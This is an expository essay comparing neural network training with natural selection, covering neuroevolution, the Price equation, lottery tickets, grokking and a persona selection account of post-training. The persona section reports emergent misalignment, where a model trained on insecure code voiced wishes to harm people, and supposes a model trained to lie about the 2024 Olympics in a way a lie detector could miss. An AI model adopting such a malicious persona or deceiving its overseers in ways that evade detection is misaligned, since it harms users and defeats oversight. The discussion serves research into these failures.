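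None of the six assumptions is completely true of living things, but the argument can do without some of them. If mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives, the argument also works for a large population, with subpopulations in place of the clone and the mutant. If genes eventually mix across the whole population, many tiny mutations can spread at once, and their sum still follows the gradient on average. That version does not cover one species splitting into two.

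Other departures weaken the equivalence more. If mutations are biased toward some directions, the average step is too. If an organism's fitness depends on what the others are doing, there may be no fixed fitness gradient to follow. The sex ratio is the standard example, since males have more offspring on average when males are rare.

In three respects, this result falls short of the equivalence between natural selection and stochastic gradient descent that people have claimed for it. The most serious is that the noise differs. If half the training examples push two parameters up together and the other half push both down, so that the true slope is zero for each, random mini-batches will move the two parameters up or down together. In the mutation model, a mutant with one parameter higher and the other lower is as common as one with both higher, and as likely to win, so the parameters move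 independently.

The step size can differ too. In gradient descent the step is a learning rate times the slope, while in the model it depends on how the chance of winning varies with fitness. The proof requires only that a fitter mutant is never less likely to win. Fitness in the model is also a score that influences who wins, whereas biologists mean the expected number of descendants, and in the model exactly one descendant always survives.

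A defender of the result can reply that it places selection within a broad family of noisy gradient methods, which also includes momentum and Adam, and doesn't need to match plain stochastic gradient descent in every detail. Randomly varying environments could also produce the missing correlations. "Fitness" in Darwin's day did mean being well suited to one's surroundings.

This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, but that claim is not very surprising, because the slope is the only thing in the model that distinguishes one direction from another. If tiny mutations produce any average movement, it has to be along the slope.

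### One network, edited and tested

*Neuroevolution* trains networks by mutation and selection, and its simplest version uses only one network. At each step, the program adds a small random number with variance σ² to every parameter. It keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old parameters. A larger β makes this test stricter. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* shows that as σ becomes small, the network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise that is independent for each parameter.

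With β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.00005, so it takes a thousand trials to match the learning rate of 0.05 that moved our weight from 1 to 1.8 in one step. When the weight is 1, the average drift per trial is 0.0008, while the noise is about 0.01.

If the program accepts only changes that don't increase the loss, which corresponds to an infinite β, the average step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In our example it would be about 0.004 wherever the weight was, as long as mutations stayed small compared with the distance to 3. This is gradient descent with the length of the gradient normalized. That settles the worry about step size in this setting, since a smooth test gives ordinary gradient descent and an all-or-nothing test gives the normalized kind. The worry about noise remains, because mini-batch noise is not independent for each parameter.

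The paper explicitly states that a population is not required. But it also notes that more elaborate schemes, with populations of communicating networks or mutations to the architecture, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

### Many candidates, one survivor

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) use the Gillespie-Orr model from population genetics, in which selection is strong and mutations are rare enough for each to spread through the population according to its own fitness effect. Their algorithms generate random changes to a network's parameters, test each separately, and keep the best. They prove that the update approaches a gradient step as the number of changes tested goes to infinity and the learning rate goes to zero.

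Unlike the case of the clone and the mutant, this process can have any number of rivals. The candidates are generated blindly, and the direction comes entirely from choosing the best one. The winner becomes the only parent for the next round, so the variety among candidates is lost at every step.

The theorem's infinity condition is demanding. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. With two parameters, one direction in six is within 30 degrees. With a hundred parameters, about one in 10³¹ is. Current networks have billions of parameters, so no program could find their gradients by trying random directions.

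Yet 20 candidates per step were enough to bring a digit-recognition network of 9,854 parameters to over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the updates in ordinary training are. In their network, updates from different mini-batches of four images were most often about 80 degrees apart, so a candidate only has to land near one of many acceptable directions, rather than match the full gradient. This explanation is plausible, but it separates the practical result from the theorem, which was about converging on a single gradient step.

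### One list of parameters for a whole population

In the results so far, the population between steps consists of a single parent. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) instead treats a list of parameters as the average genome of a whole asexual population, whose genomes are spread around that average in a bell curve. When the spread is small, selection moves the average by the population's variance times the slope of the logarithm of fitness, so the variance acts as the learning rate.

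We can check this with our loss. Suppose the fitness of a weight is e^(−loss), and a population's weights have mean 1 and variance 0.005. Selection moves the mean to 1.077, while a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.005 moves a single network from 1 to 1.080. When the variance and learning rate are both 0.05, selection moves the mean to 1.57 and the gradient step moves the network to 1.8. The match gets worse as the variance grows because the weights cover a wider range, over which the slope of the loss changes more.

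Mutation keeps widening the population, so Grimmer has to keep the spread small by following only part of it. Which part he follows is partly a matter of chance, and this shifts the average at random, as genetic drift does. He derives how large the shift must be:

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

Here W is the variance of the random shift, μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation, I indicates that mutation adds the same amount in every direction, and V and V′ are the variances of the tracked group before and after. If the tracked group's variance stays the same, the random shift has the same variance as mutation. Grimmer argues that stochastic gradient descent with this noise added is a scientifically valid simulation of Darwinian evolution. Adam needs a change to its momentum to qualify.

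Grimmer presents this as an improvement on earlier work. He objects that the test with β comes from the physics of heat and has no counterpart in population genetics. He finds the algorithms of Kucharavy and colleagues closer to biology, but says they don't account for differences in variance between directions. In his view, Frank's law classifies the parts of an algorithm but does not show which evolutionary process could produce them. Grimmer also lets the environment change between generations, which corresponds to a new mini-batch at each step and so allows for correlated noise.

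His result weakens the claim that the mathematics works only for a lineage of one. The population can be as large as we like, so long as the part we track stays tightly clustered. But the computer running the algorithm stores only the average, as a forester might record only the mean height of a million trees. The same arithmetic may describe a population in one use and a single network in another. Ordinary training uses it to update a single network, without the noise that Grimmer's simulation requires.

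Grimmer also says that evolution can happen in any material that has inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, including neural networks. This is true of a population of networks that someone copies and mutates, but it doesn't explain where the variation and differential reproduction would come from when there is only one network.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

These results can be read as making gradient descent a form of selection. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026), which trains networks by random mutation, takes this position. It argues that the average accepted mutation follows the negative gradient when mutations are small, and calls backpropagation "a special form of mutation–selection dynamics". Mutations can also be large, and selection can use other tests, so on this view selection is the general process and gradient descent is a limiting case.

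Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reaches a similar view, mainly by analogy. Training takes a vast amount of data and incorporates new information slowly, and learning a new skill can wreck an old one. Evolution has these features too, while human learning is quick and fairly durable. He therefore compares training to evolution, and human learning to what a trained model does with the text in front of it. He adds in a footnote that, under a few assumptions, evolution's limiting behaviour is gradient descent, and backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the same update.

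Buckman's comparison between training and evolution doesn't depend on the footnote, because training could occupy the same place in an AI system as evolution does in human history even if it worked by an entirely different mechanism. In the footnote, Buckman treats the method of calculation as a detail, but whether a change is variational or transformational depends on that method.

The limit results show that selection with tiny mutations climbs a gradient on average, which is a reason to call this kind of selection a noisy form of gradient ascent. They don't show that everything that climbs a gradient does so by selection, though people draw that conclusion from them. In the same way, the fact that evaporation dries a shirt doesn't show that a spin dryer works by evaporation.

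The Price equation makes the difference precise by splitting the change in an average into a selection term and a transmission term. In the earlier example of the weight of 1 with mutants at 1.01 and 0.99, the parent first splits into a clone and a mutant, which shifts the average of the pair by 0.005 up or down. This is a transmission effect, and it averages zero because both directions are equally likely. When one of the pair then displaces the other, the average shifts again, and with the chances of 51% and 49% the expected shift is +0.0001. This shift is a covariance between weight and success, so all of the average movement comes from the selection term. In gradient descent, all of the movement comes from the transmission term, even though the limit theorems establish that the totals agree.

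The one-network version of the program edits a network and sometimes undoes the edit, so someone might object that there was never a pair. Arthur holds that this makes no difference. In his example of a lottery ticket that comes to match a winning number, it doesn't matter whether we copy the right digits to a new ticket or erase the wrong ones on the old. If we count only the one network, all its changes do go into the transmission term. But the mutation procedure is a borderline case that we can count as either selection or transmission, because each trial has two sets of parameters and a test that compares them.

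We can't do the same for gradient descent. Suppose we treated the old and new weights as competing variants, with the new one always selected. With a learning rate of 0.3, the step from 1 to 5.8 nearly doubled the loss, yet the new weight would still have been selected. Fitness would then have nothing to do with performance. Gradient descent does use information about performance, but only to construct the next weight, before there are two weights to compare.

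The second reading, which seems better, is that the results hold where selection has lost most of what sets it apart, so they can't settle whether gradient descent is selection. The clone-and-mutant model and the algorithms of Kucharavy and colleagues keep only one parent between steps. Grimmer's population can be large, but the part he tracks must vary so little that the slope is nearly the same for all its members. When mutations are large or variants are far apart, selection and gradient descent differ in what they find as well as in how they work.

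On the curve x cos(0.15πx), gradient descent from 0 settled in the shallower minimum. A program that tries random changes and keeps improvements could also start at 0, happen to try a change of +7, and keep it because the value there is about −6.9, far below anything near the start. It would not have to pass through the higher values in between. With infinitesimal mutations, it could not have made that jump and would have followed the same path as gradient descent.

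## Is there a population inside a single training run?

In the Price equation, every training step of a single network falls under the transmission term, but that term could also contain competition among the network's parts. A training run could therefore contain a population of things smaller than the network. People have proposed at least three kinds: the answers a network gives, the circuits inside it, and the characters it can imitate.

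### A test for selection

A process counts as selection here if it meets three conditions:

1. Several variants exist at the same time.
2. The variants differ in how well they do.
3. Their shares change because of that difference, while the variants themselves stay as they were.

A share can be a head count, a probability or a strength. Moths hunted by birds pass the test, but the network whose weight went from 1 to 1.8 fails because it is a single network that changed.

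Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, set a stricter standard. They wanted an account that would cover genes, the immune system and operant learning (learning from reward and punishment) without being too general to be informative. Their account requires replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication has to alternate with interaction, so that changes that arise in copying spread or vanish because of how their bearers fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of replication likewise treats selection as two processes.

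The test above deliberately doesn't require copying. George Price pointed out that "selection" had an older meaning than Darwin's, picking a subset out of a set, and he wanted a theory that covered both. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) separates this broad sense from Darwinian evolution. For Darwinian evolution it uses John Maynard Smith's definition, under which the things that evolve must multiply and pass on their differences, with occasional errors. Fire multiplies but has no heredity, so it never adapts. A mule is alive but doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't multiply.

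Fernando and colleagues measured the practical difference that copying makes. They searched for a controller that would steer a simulated robot towards a white triangle and past a white rectangle in very uneven light. Every method used the same random mutations and had 8 million trials, and a perfect controller scored 1. Methods that improved one candidate at a time, with many fresh starts, averaged 0.15 or less. A population that gave more trials to its better members but never copied them averaged 0.38. The same algorithm with copying scored 1 in all 85 runs. This was one noisy task, and none of the methods used a gradient, so the result doesn't show how gradient descent compares with them. It does show that competition without copying is a weaker process than the selection with copying that biologists study.

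### Selection without copying in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a version of this argument. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain learns by selection among groups of tightly connected neurons. The groups respond to a given stimulus to different degrees, and learning strengthens the connections in those that respond well and weakens them in the others. Francis Crick, who had moved from molecular biology to neuroscience, found no worthwhile analogy with natural selection in the book, but the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod found a close one.

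Fernando and colleagues think that the two were using different senses of "selection". If we treat a neuronal group's pattern of connections as the variant, and the group's chance of firing as that variant's share, then Edelman's theory describes selection in Price's broad sense. But no group passes its pattern on to another group, so they conclude that the theory isn't Darwinian, despite its title.

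Crick also objected to Edelman's account of a simulation in which distinct groups emerged from a confused mass of connections. He thought this change was too extreme to call the selection of groups, and asked why Edelman didn't simply talk about "group formation". The groups failed the test's third condition because they didn't exist at the start. Crick accepted that the simulation showed selection among synapses, the individual connections, but he remarked that a theory of synaptic selection would describe almost every theory of neural nets, which makes it a weak claim.

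Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory has a better claim to meeting the third condition. It holds that the developing brain grows more connections than it needs, and experience then stabilizes the useful ones while the rest disappear, so the connections do exist beforehand. In the theory's original form, however, growth and pruning happen only once, whereas evolution repeats the cycle and builds on the results. There is more recent evidence that adult brains keep forming and losing connections, which would allow repeated rounds.

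### Sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, the network produces several answers to a question, and a training program scores each one and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The answers exist side by side and some score better than others, so the first two conditions hold.

The easiest way to see whether the answers' shares change in the right way is to take a policy (a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) with only two answers. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0. The policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. An answer's probability is e^logit divided by the sum of e^logit over both answers. If both logits are 0, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the average reward is 0.5.

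The simplest method, the policy gradient, moves each logit in proportion to the slope of the average reward. For answer i that slope is

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. For A it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for B it is −0.25. After one step of size 1 the logits are 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of A is 0.622.

In replicator dynamics, the standard model of how shares change under selection, each variant grows at a rate that depends on its fitness. If we treat reward as fitness, we multiply each share by e^reward and rescale so that the shares add up to 1. A's share becomes 0.5e / (0.5e + 0.5), or 0.731.

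The two updates move in the same direction but by different amounts. The policy-gradient formula contains an extra factor of pᵢ, so a rare answer gains very little however good it is. If A had started at 1%, the policy gradient would have raised it to 1.02%, while replicator dynamics would have raised it to 2.7%. The natural gradient, which Frank includes in his classification of learning methods, removes the extra factor. In the original example, a natural-gradient step of size 1 raises A's logit by 1 relative to B's, which gives the replicator result of 0.731.

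Other researchers have found the same link in models of learning in people and animals. Fernando and colleagues describe a 1997 result by Börgers and Sarin, that a simple reinforcement learner follows a replicator equation when its steps are very small. They also describe a 2011 result by Loewenstein. If synapses change according to how reward and neural activity vary together, the probability of each choice obeys

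dpᵢ/dt = ηpᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where η is a learning rate, Rᵢ is the average reward for choice i and R̄ the average reward overall. This holds whatever the finer details of the synapses.

So the answers pass the test. The text of A is the same before and after the step, and its share grew because it scored better than B. But A did not make copies of itself, any more than a successful behaviour does in trial-and-error learning. Similarly, a cook who makes two soups, notices which one the customers finish, and then makes it more often has learned to change the mix of soups without changing either soup. Fernando and colleagues make the related point that nothing replicates when somebody solves an equation of this type on a computer.

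They also say that reinforcement learning of this kind selects from existing answers and produces nothing new. That is true of the two-answer policy, where each answer has its own logit, but not when answers share parameters, as they do in any real network.

Suppose a policy can give a short, a medium or a long answer, and a single parameter θ controls all three, with logits θ, 2θ and 3θ. At θ = 0 each has a probability of one third. The program samples one answer, the short one, which gets a reward of −1. The step changes θ by the reward times the difference between this answer's length (1) and the average length (2), which is −1 × (1 − 2) = +1. The probabilities are now 9% for the short answer, 24% for the medium one and 67% for the long one.

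The long answer doubled its share, though the program never sampled or scored it. Replicator dynamics would have cut the short answer to 16% and left the other two at 42% each, because they had performed equally well. The long answer rose above the medium one because of the way θ connects them, not because of any difference in performance.

The second half of the third condition requires that shares change *because* variants did well or badly, and an answer that nobody has tried has done neither. Someone could object that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so no answer is strictly new and training only shifts shares. The three-answer policy fits that description, since the long answer started at one third. But nearly all of a language model's possible answers are untried. Fernando and colleagues give a figure of about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 units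 long, and there are far more possible paragraphs, so any batch of samples contains a vanishingly small share of them.

This spillover is mostly what developers want. A model that improved only on the questions and answers it had seen in training would be of little use. The improvement on new questions comes from the change in the parameters, so selection among the sampled answers can't explain it on its own.

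Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, is even harder to describe as selection among answers. Raising the probability of one possible next word does lower the total probability of the others. But the program raises the probability of the word that comes next in the text, whether or not the model would ever have produced it, rather than scoring words the model tries.

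### Circuits and features

A circuit is a set of connected units inside a network that does a particular job. A feature is something in the input that units respond to, such as an edge in a picture. If a network contains many circuits from the start and training only strengthens the useful ones, the circuits could be the population.

The best-known version of this idea is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin put forward in 2018. They trained a randomly initialized network and deleted all but its largest weights. Then they reset the surviving weights to their original random values and trained this much smaller network by itself, and it did about as well as the full one. Many people took this to mean that the random network already contained a small subnetwork that was good at the task, the "winning ticket", and that training picked it out.

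*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, argues that the strong form of this reading is implausible. Edge detectors may well turn up by chance in a random network, but a unit that reliably responds to dogs is much less likely to, because there are far too many possible circuits of that complexity for even a very large network to contain most of them. One commenter adds that the original experiment shows that the subnetwork can learn the task when trained alone, not that training "finds" the ticket. This result is compatible with the subnetwork's weights doing something else during the original run.

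A later experiment seems to support the strong reading, but the deletion it relies on shapes the circuit, as training normally does. Researchers kept a network's random weights fixed and adjusted only which of them to delete. The result classified a standard set of small photographs with about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Deletion changes what the remaining units compute, so the circuit need not have been there all along, even though no weight changed its value. Suppose every pair of units had several connections with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. We could produce any whole-number weight by deleting some of them, keeping 1 and 4, for example, to make 5. We could carve out almost any circuit this way, and it would be odd to say that the network had contained them all.

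The lottery ticket hypothesis also needed revising. Frankle and colleagues later found that in larger networks, resetting the weights that survived pruning to their initial values no longer worked. They had to reset them to the values they had reached a little way into training. Gradient descent had already shaped those values, so in these networks training partly makes the ticket itself.

*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proposes a different set of tickets. When the parameters of a network move only a little from their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

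f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀)

where x is the input, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. Each entry in ∇f is a function of the input that depends only on the starting point. So these entries work as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to add. Researchers call this the tangent-space picture, and it becomes more accurate as networks get wider, because each parameter then has to move less.

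In this example, the approximation is close when the weights change only slightly. A network with two weights in a chain outputs uvx. With u = v = 1, it outputs x, and each weight's fixed feature is also x. If training raises both weights to 1.1, the approximation gives 1.2x and the true output is 1.21x, but at 2 the approximation gives 3x and the true output is 4x.

The features in the tangent-space picture nearly pass the test, because they all exist at the start and stay fixed while only their weights change. The post says that training throws out the tickets that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random. But each ticket is a whole set of changes Δθ, a candidate solution to a system of equations, and training throws tickets out only in the sense that solving 2w = 6 throws out every number except 3. No computer stores the rejected numbers, and none of them becomes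 less common as a competitor spreads. The features also don't have shares in the ordinary sense, because their weights can be negative and one weight can grow without another shrinking.

Real networks may not work this way. Commenters on the post say that models built strictly on fixed features generally do worse than the networks they imitate, though not by much, and mostly on fairly easy problems. These models also can't account for feature learning, because the function each unit computes never changes. When a network does learn features, its units come to respond to things they didn't respond to before, so the variants themselves have changed. That is a transformational change by definition, and Crick's phrase "group formation" would describe it well.

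Some networks contain something closer to a population than the tangent-space picture suggests. When a path through the network consists of two weights in a chain, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Suppose two paths each have both weights at 0.5, giving each a strength of 0.25, and strengthening the second path reduces the loss twice as fast. If the learning rate is such that the first path's weights increase by 10%, the second path's weights increase by 20%, and the strengths grow by 21% and 44%. The first path would also have grown by 21% if it had started at half the strength with its two weights still equal. Reproduction likewise produces growth in proportion to what is already there, and a path whose weights are both zero stays at zero, as an absent variant does. Stronger or more useful paths can pull ahead, and the weaker ones stop growing once the paths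 together have brought the loss down.

This argument holds only to the extent that each path carries a fixed feature. In a deep network, the early weights in a path also determine what the path responds to, so a step that strengthens the path can change the feature it carries.

Schaub (2019) makes the boldest claim for a population inside a single run, suggesting in *What are Neural Networks made of?* that training a network is a form of genetic programming. Genetic programming keeps a collection of small computer programs, tests them, discards the poor ones, and makes new ones by swapping random pieces between pairs of the rest. In his account, the network's features are the candidate programs. The gradient evaluates them all at once, a step strengthens the useful ones, and the random initial parameters supply new combinations. As a simple feature gets stronger, random combinations that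 contain it rise above the noise, and the gradient can then act on them.

Schaub calls his arguments only somewhat plausible, and he didn't test them. To show that the population is big enough, he multiplies 512 text positions by 16 attention heads and 1,024 units, which gives over 8 million candidates in each layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. But all 512 positions use the same parameters, and each head gets only a share of the 1,024 units, so the number of features that training can strengthen separately is thousands of times smaller. He also says that the model pairs features at random because the parameters that pair them start out random, but training adjusts those parameters too. Schaub himself notes that strengthening the simple features changes the combinations built on them, so the candidates don't stay the same.

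The clearest case of circuits competing comes from research on *grokking*. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tables of arithmetic could learn the training examples perfectly but fail on new ones, then start getting the new ones right after much more training. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed one such network, which had learned to use sines and cosines to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. This general circuit had grown gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers, and performance on new examples improved suddenly when training removed the memorized part.

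Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a reason for this in the same year. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so favors circuits that produce the same output with smaller parameters. Memorizing more examples requires larger parameters, while a general method needs parameters of about the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favor the general circuit only if there are enough training examples. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorizing if they continued training it on too few examples, and they found that it did.

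Late in grokking, the network contains two circuits, and the more efficient one's share of the output grows because it is more efficient. This passes the test fairly well. The earlier stage does not, because the general circuit didn't exist at the start, and gradient descent had to build it before the two could compete.

### Personas

Large language models may contain a stranger kind of population. To predict text well, a model has to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would write. The characters it can simulate in this way are called personas. After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the model behave as a helpful assistant.

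Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat this as a choice among personas. The three work at the AI company Anthropic, and they say that the general idea isn't new. According to their model, pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the character called the Assistant is like. Post-training then updates the distribution. If an episode pairs an input with a certain response, the hypotheses on which the Assistant would respond that way gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so what a user writes can shift it further. To predict what an AI assistant will do, they suggest asking what the Assistant would do. (The behavioral selection model, despite its name, is a separate proposal about which motivations training favours.)

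This is Bayesian updating, as in the coin example. Suppose the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 90%, a sloppy one with probability 9% and a malicious one with probability 1%. The careful one would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time, the sloppy one 20% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. After one training episode with that code, the probabilities are 26%, 51% and 23%. After two, they are 1%, 36% and 63%. The malicious programmer is now the most probable, although none of the three has changed.

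Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express wishes to harm people. On their account, insecure code is evidence about the Assistant's character. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. This fits the account, since writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

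Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that post-training draws on an existing stock:

- Tools that break a network's activity down into features usually still work after post-training, which means that most of the features have survived it.
- One feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in a model from OpenAI also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.
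- Researchers found a direction in the activity of several models that runs from assistant-like characters to very different ones, and the same direction was already there before post-training.

"Persona vectors" is Anthropic's name for patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues report that both prompts and training can strengthen or weaken these patterns. They see this as a sign that training works much like a prompt, which can only bring out what the model already has.

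One criticism is that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, somebody could have said that it had adopted the persona of a careless programmer. In the worked example, malice starts out unlikely but eventually wins because each episode multiplies its odds against carelessness by four. If both kinds of programmer were equally likely to write the code, the odds would stay at nine to one in favour of carelessness. So the explanation depends on whether a malicious programmer would be more likely than a careless one to write the training examples. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of the computer access to files without being asked to, which looks worse than ordinary carelessness, though programmers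 in a hurry do that too. The bird names are better evidence, since it's hard to imagine how the opposite result could have supported the persona selection model.

Even if post-training selects from a stock of personas, it could still alter the one it selects. Marks and colleagues say that post-training "refines" the Assistant, and they compare this to how evolution adapted the bones of the vertebrate forelimb into different limbs for different animals. In that comparison, the persona changes shape as the bones did, so the account of the persona is transformational, whatever the model is called.

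They consider a stronger claim, that fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the model already had, and conclude that it is somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one study, under 1% of features appeared only after post-training, and these often concerned things like refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. That figure may be too low, because features left over from pre-training may be easier for current tools to interpret, and so easier to find. The model also has to learn the format Anthropic models use to call other software, which no character in the pre-training text knew. Reweighting can't teach it that format, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

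Marks and colleagues report one result that is hard to explain as a choice of persona for the Assistant. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would work out a probability with dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same pattern held over 50 versions of the test, while the model before post-training was usually close to even. If training had only changed who plays the Assistant, it shouldn't have affected the model's predictions of a user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues mention several possible explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. That would be the same sort of spillover as in the policy with one shared parameter, where a penalty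 for short answers made untried long ones more common.

It can be very hard to tell from a model's answers whether training has altered a persona or selected a different one. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Training could turn Alice into someone who lies about the Olympics, or it could leave both personas unchanged and switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob wouldn't be lying, because he doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. The answers would be the same in both cases, but a tool that detects the activity associated with lying might catch the altered Alice and would probably miss the switch to Bob.

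When traits vary by degrees, there may be no difference between altering a persona and selecting another one. Turning up a persona vector for flattery by a tenth gives a slightly more flattering Assistant. We could say that training had altered the old persona, or that it had selected a neighbouring one from a continuous range. The two descriptions differ only when training takes the Assistant outside the range that pre-training covered. We could test for this by looking for a prompt that makes the pre-trained model behave in the same way. If one exists, selection is enough to explain the behaviour. If an extensive search finds none, alteration becomes more likely.

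Training probably both selects and transforms, with the balance depending on how much post-training there is. Evidence on how much post-training can add is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in the pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. They also note that networks have become superhuman at chess and Go starting from random parameters, with no human games to learn from and so no stock of personas to draw on. Some critics expect heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually, for instance by stretching what counts as "honest", until it no longer resembles any character in the original text. Marks and colleagues wrote that they had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, as developers substantially scaled up post-training,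 but that it plausibly could.

Pre-training is different, because a network with random parameters can't simulate anybody. Gradient descent first has to build whatever personas post-training draws on.

### The same run at two levels

Whether a run contains selection depends partly on what we count as the population. In the two-answer policy, suppose the program draws a thousand answers before the step and a thousand after it. About 500 of the first thousand and 622 of the second will be A, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.622. If the answers are the population, the whole rise is in the selection term, because A's reward is still 1 and B's is still 0, so the change is variational at the level of outputs. If the population is the one network, the whole rise is in the transmission term, so the change is transformational at the level of parameters.

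Both descriptions are correct. The parameters determine the shares of the answers, but many different parameter settings would give A 62.2% of the time, and those settings could give quite different answers to some other question. The scores of the sampled answers are usually enough to predict which of them will become more common. To predict answers that nobody sampled, or what the model will do with a new kind of question, we need to know how the parameters changed. In the Olympics example, a count of the model's answers would be the same whether Alice had learned to lie or Bob had taken her place.

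## Does it matter that one network is modified rather than picked from many?

A program could find a network with low loss by generating networks at random and keeping the first one whose loss is low enough, or by starting with one network and changing it until its loss is low. If training amounts to the random pick, only the make-up of the pool that networks are drawn from matters, and the starting point and the steps taken during training should make no difference. If training modifies one network, both can affect the result.

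Gradient descent modifies one network, but its results might have the same spread as those of networks picked at random from many. If so, the difference in mechanism would have few practical consequences.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes f(x) = abx. In a balanced version, a and b are both 1, while in a lopsided version, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions output x for every input x, so they have the same loss on any data and no test of their behaviour can distinguish them.

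Suppose we train each network for one step on an example with input 1 and correct output 2. The loss is (ab − 2)², with slopes 2(ab − 2)b for a and 2(ab − 2)a for b. In the balanced network, both slopes are −2. With a learning rate of 0.001, each weight moves to 1.002 and the output rises from 1 to 1.004. In the lopsided network, the slopes are −0.2 for a and −20 for b, so a barely moves, b goes from 0.1 to 0.12, and the output rises from 1 to 1.200. The same example changes the lopsided network's output about fifty times as much.

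A single round of selection among existing variants couldn't separate the two kinds of network. If a population contained equal numbers of each and we copied the networks with the lowest loss, we would copy all of them, because their losses would be equal.

But selection usually runs for many rounds, and the two networks would have different offspring. Suppose each offspring's weights differ from its parent's by random amounts of about 0.01. The balanced network's offspring would typically have outputs about 0.014 away from 1, while the lopsided network's would be about 0.1 away, because a change in b gets multiplied by 10. Most of the best offspring would be lopsided, so the lopsided share would grow. Selection over many generations can therefore respond to the same hidden difference as a gradient step does.

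This reply is correct, and it shows that the example doesn't distinguish gradient descent from evolution. Both build on an earlier state, and the example only separates procedures that do this from procedures that draw a new sample each time.

The starting point also affects where training ends. Under gradient descent with small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays almost constant. The balanced network ends with both weights near 1.41, and the lopsided one ends with weights near 10 and 0.2. Both now output 2x, but their different weights would affect any further training.

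A random pick would have no such memory, but it would be more likely to land on some networks than others. If we plot a against b, the networks whose output is within some small distance of the target form a thin strip along the curve ab = 2. The strip is five times as wide near (1.41, 1.41) as near (10, 0.2), because the output changes more slowly with a and b near the first point. A random point in the strip is therefore more likely to fall along a given length of the curve where a and b are nearly equal than along the same length where they are far apart.

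### Guessing until a network fits

The volume hypothesis applies the same idea on a larger scale. Many networks can fit a set of training data perfectly, and some of them do badly on new data. According to the hypothesis, those that do well on new data take up far more of the space of possible parameters than those that do badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested whether this matters with a method they call guess and check. A program draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and discards it if not. They showed that bad fits exist by using a deliberately altered loss to train small networks that got 11 training examples right and five test examples wrong. But the networks found by guessing did about as well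 on new images as networks with similar losses trained by stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for good performance on new data, and that gradient descent's tendency to find some fits rather than others is secondary.

Guessing is only practical with tiny amounts of data. A network that assigned one of two labels by coin flip would get all 16 images right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues also used optimizers that work without gradients, such as pattern search, which tries small changes to a network and keeps those that lower the loss. Its success is evidence that good performance doesn't depend on gradients, but not evidence about random picking, because pattern search also modifies one network.

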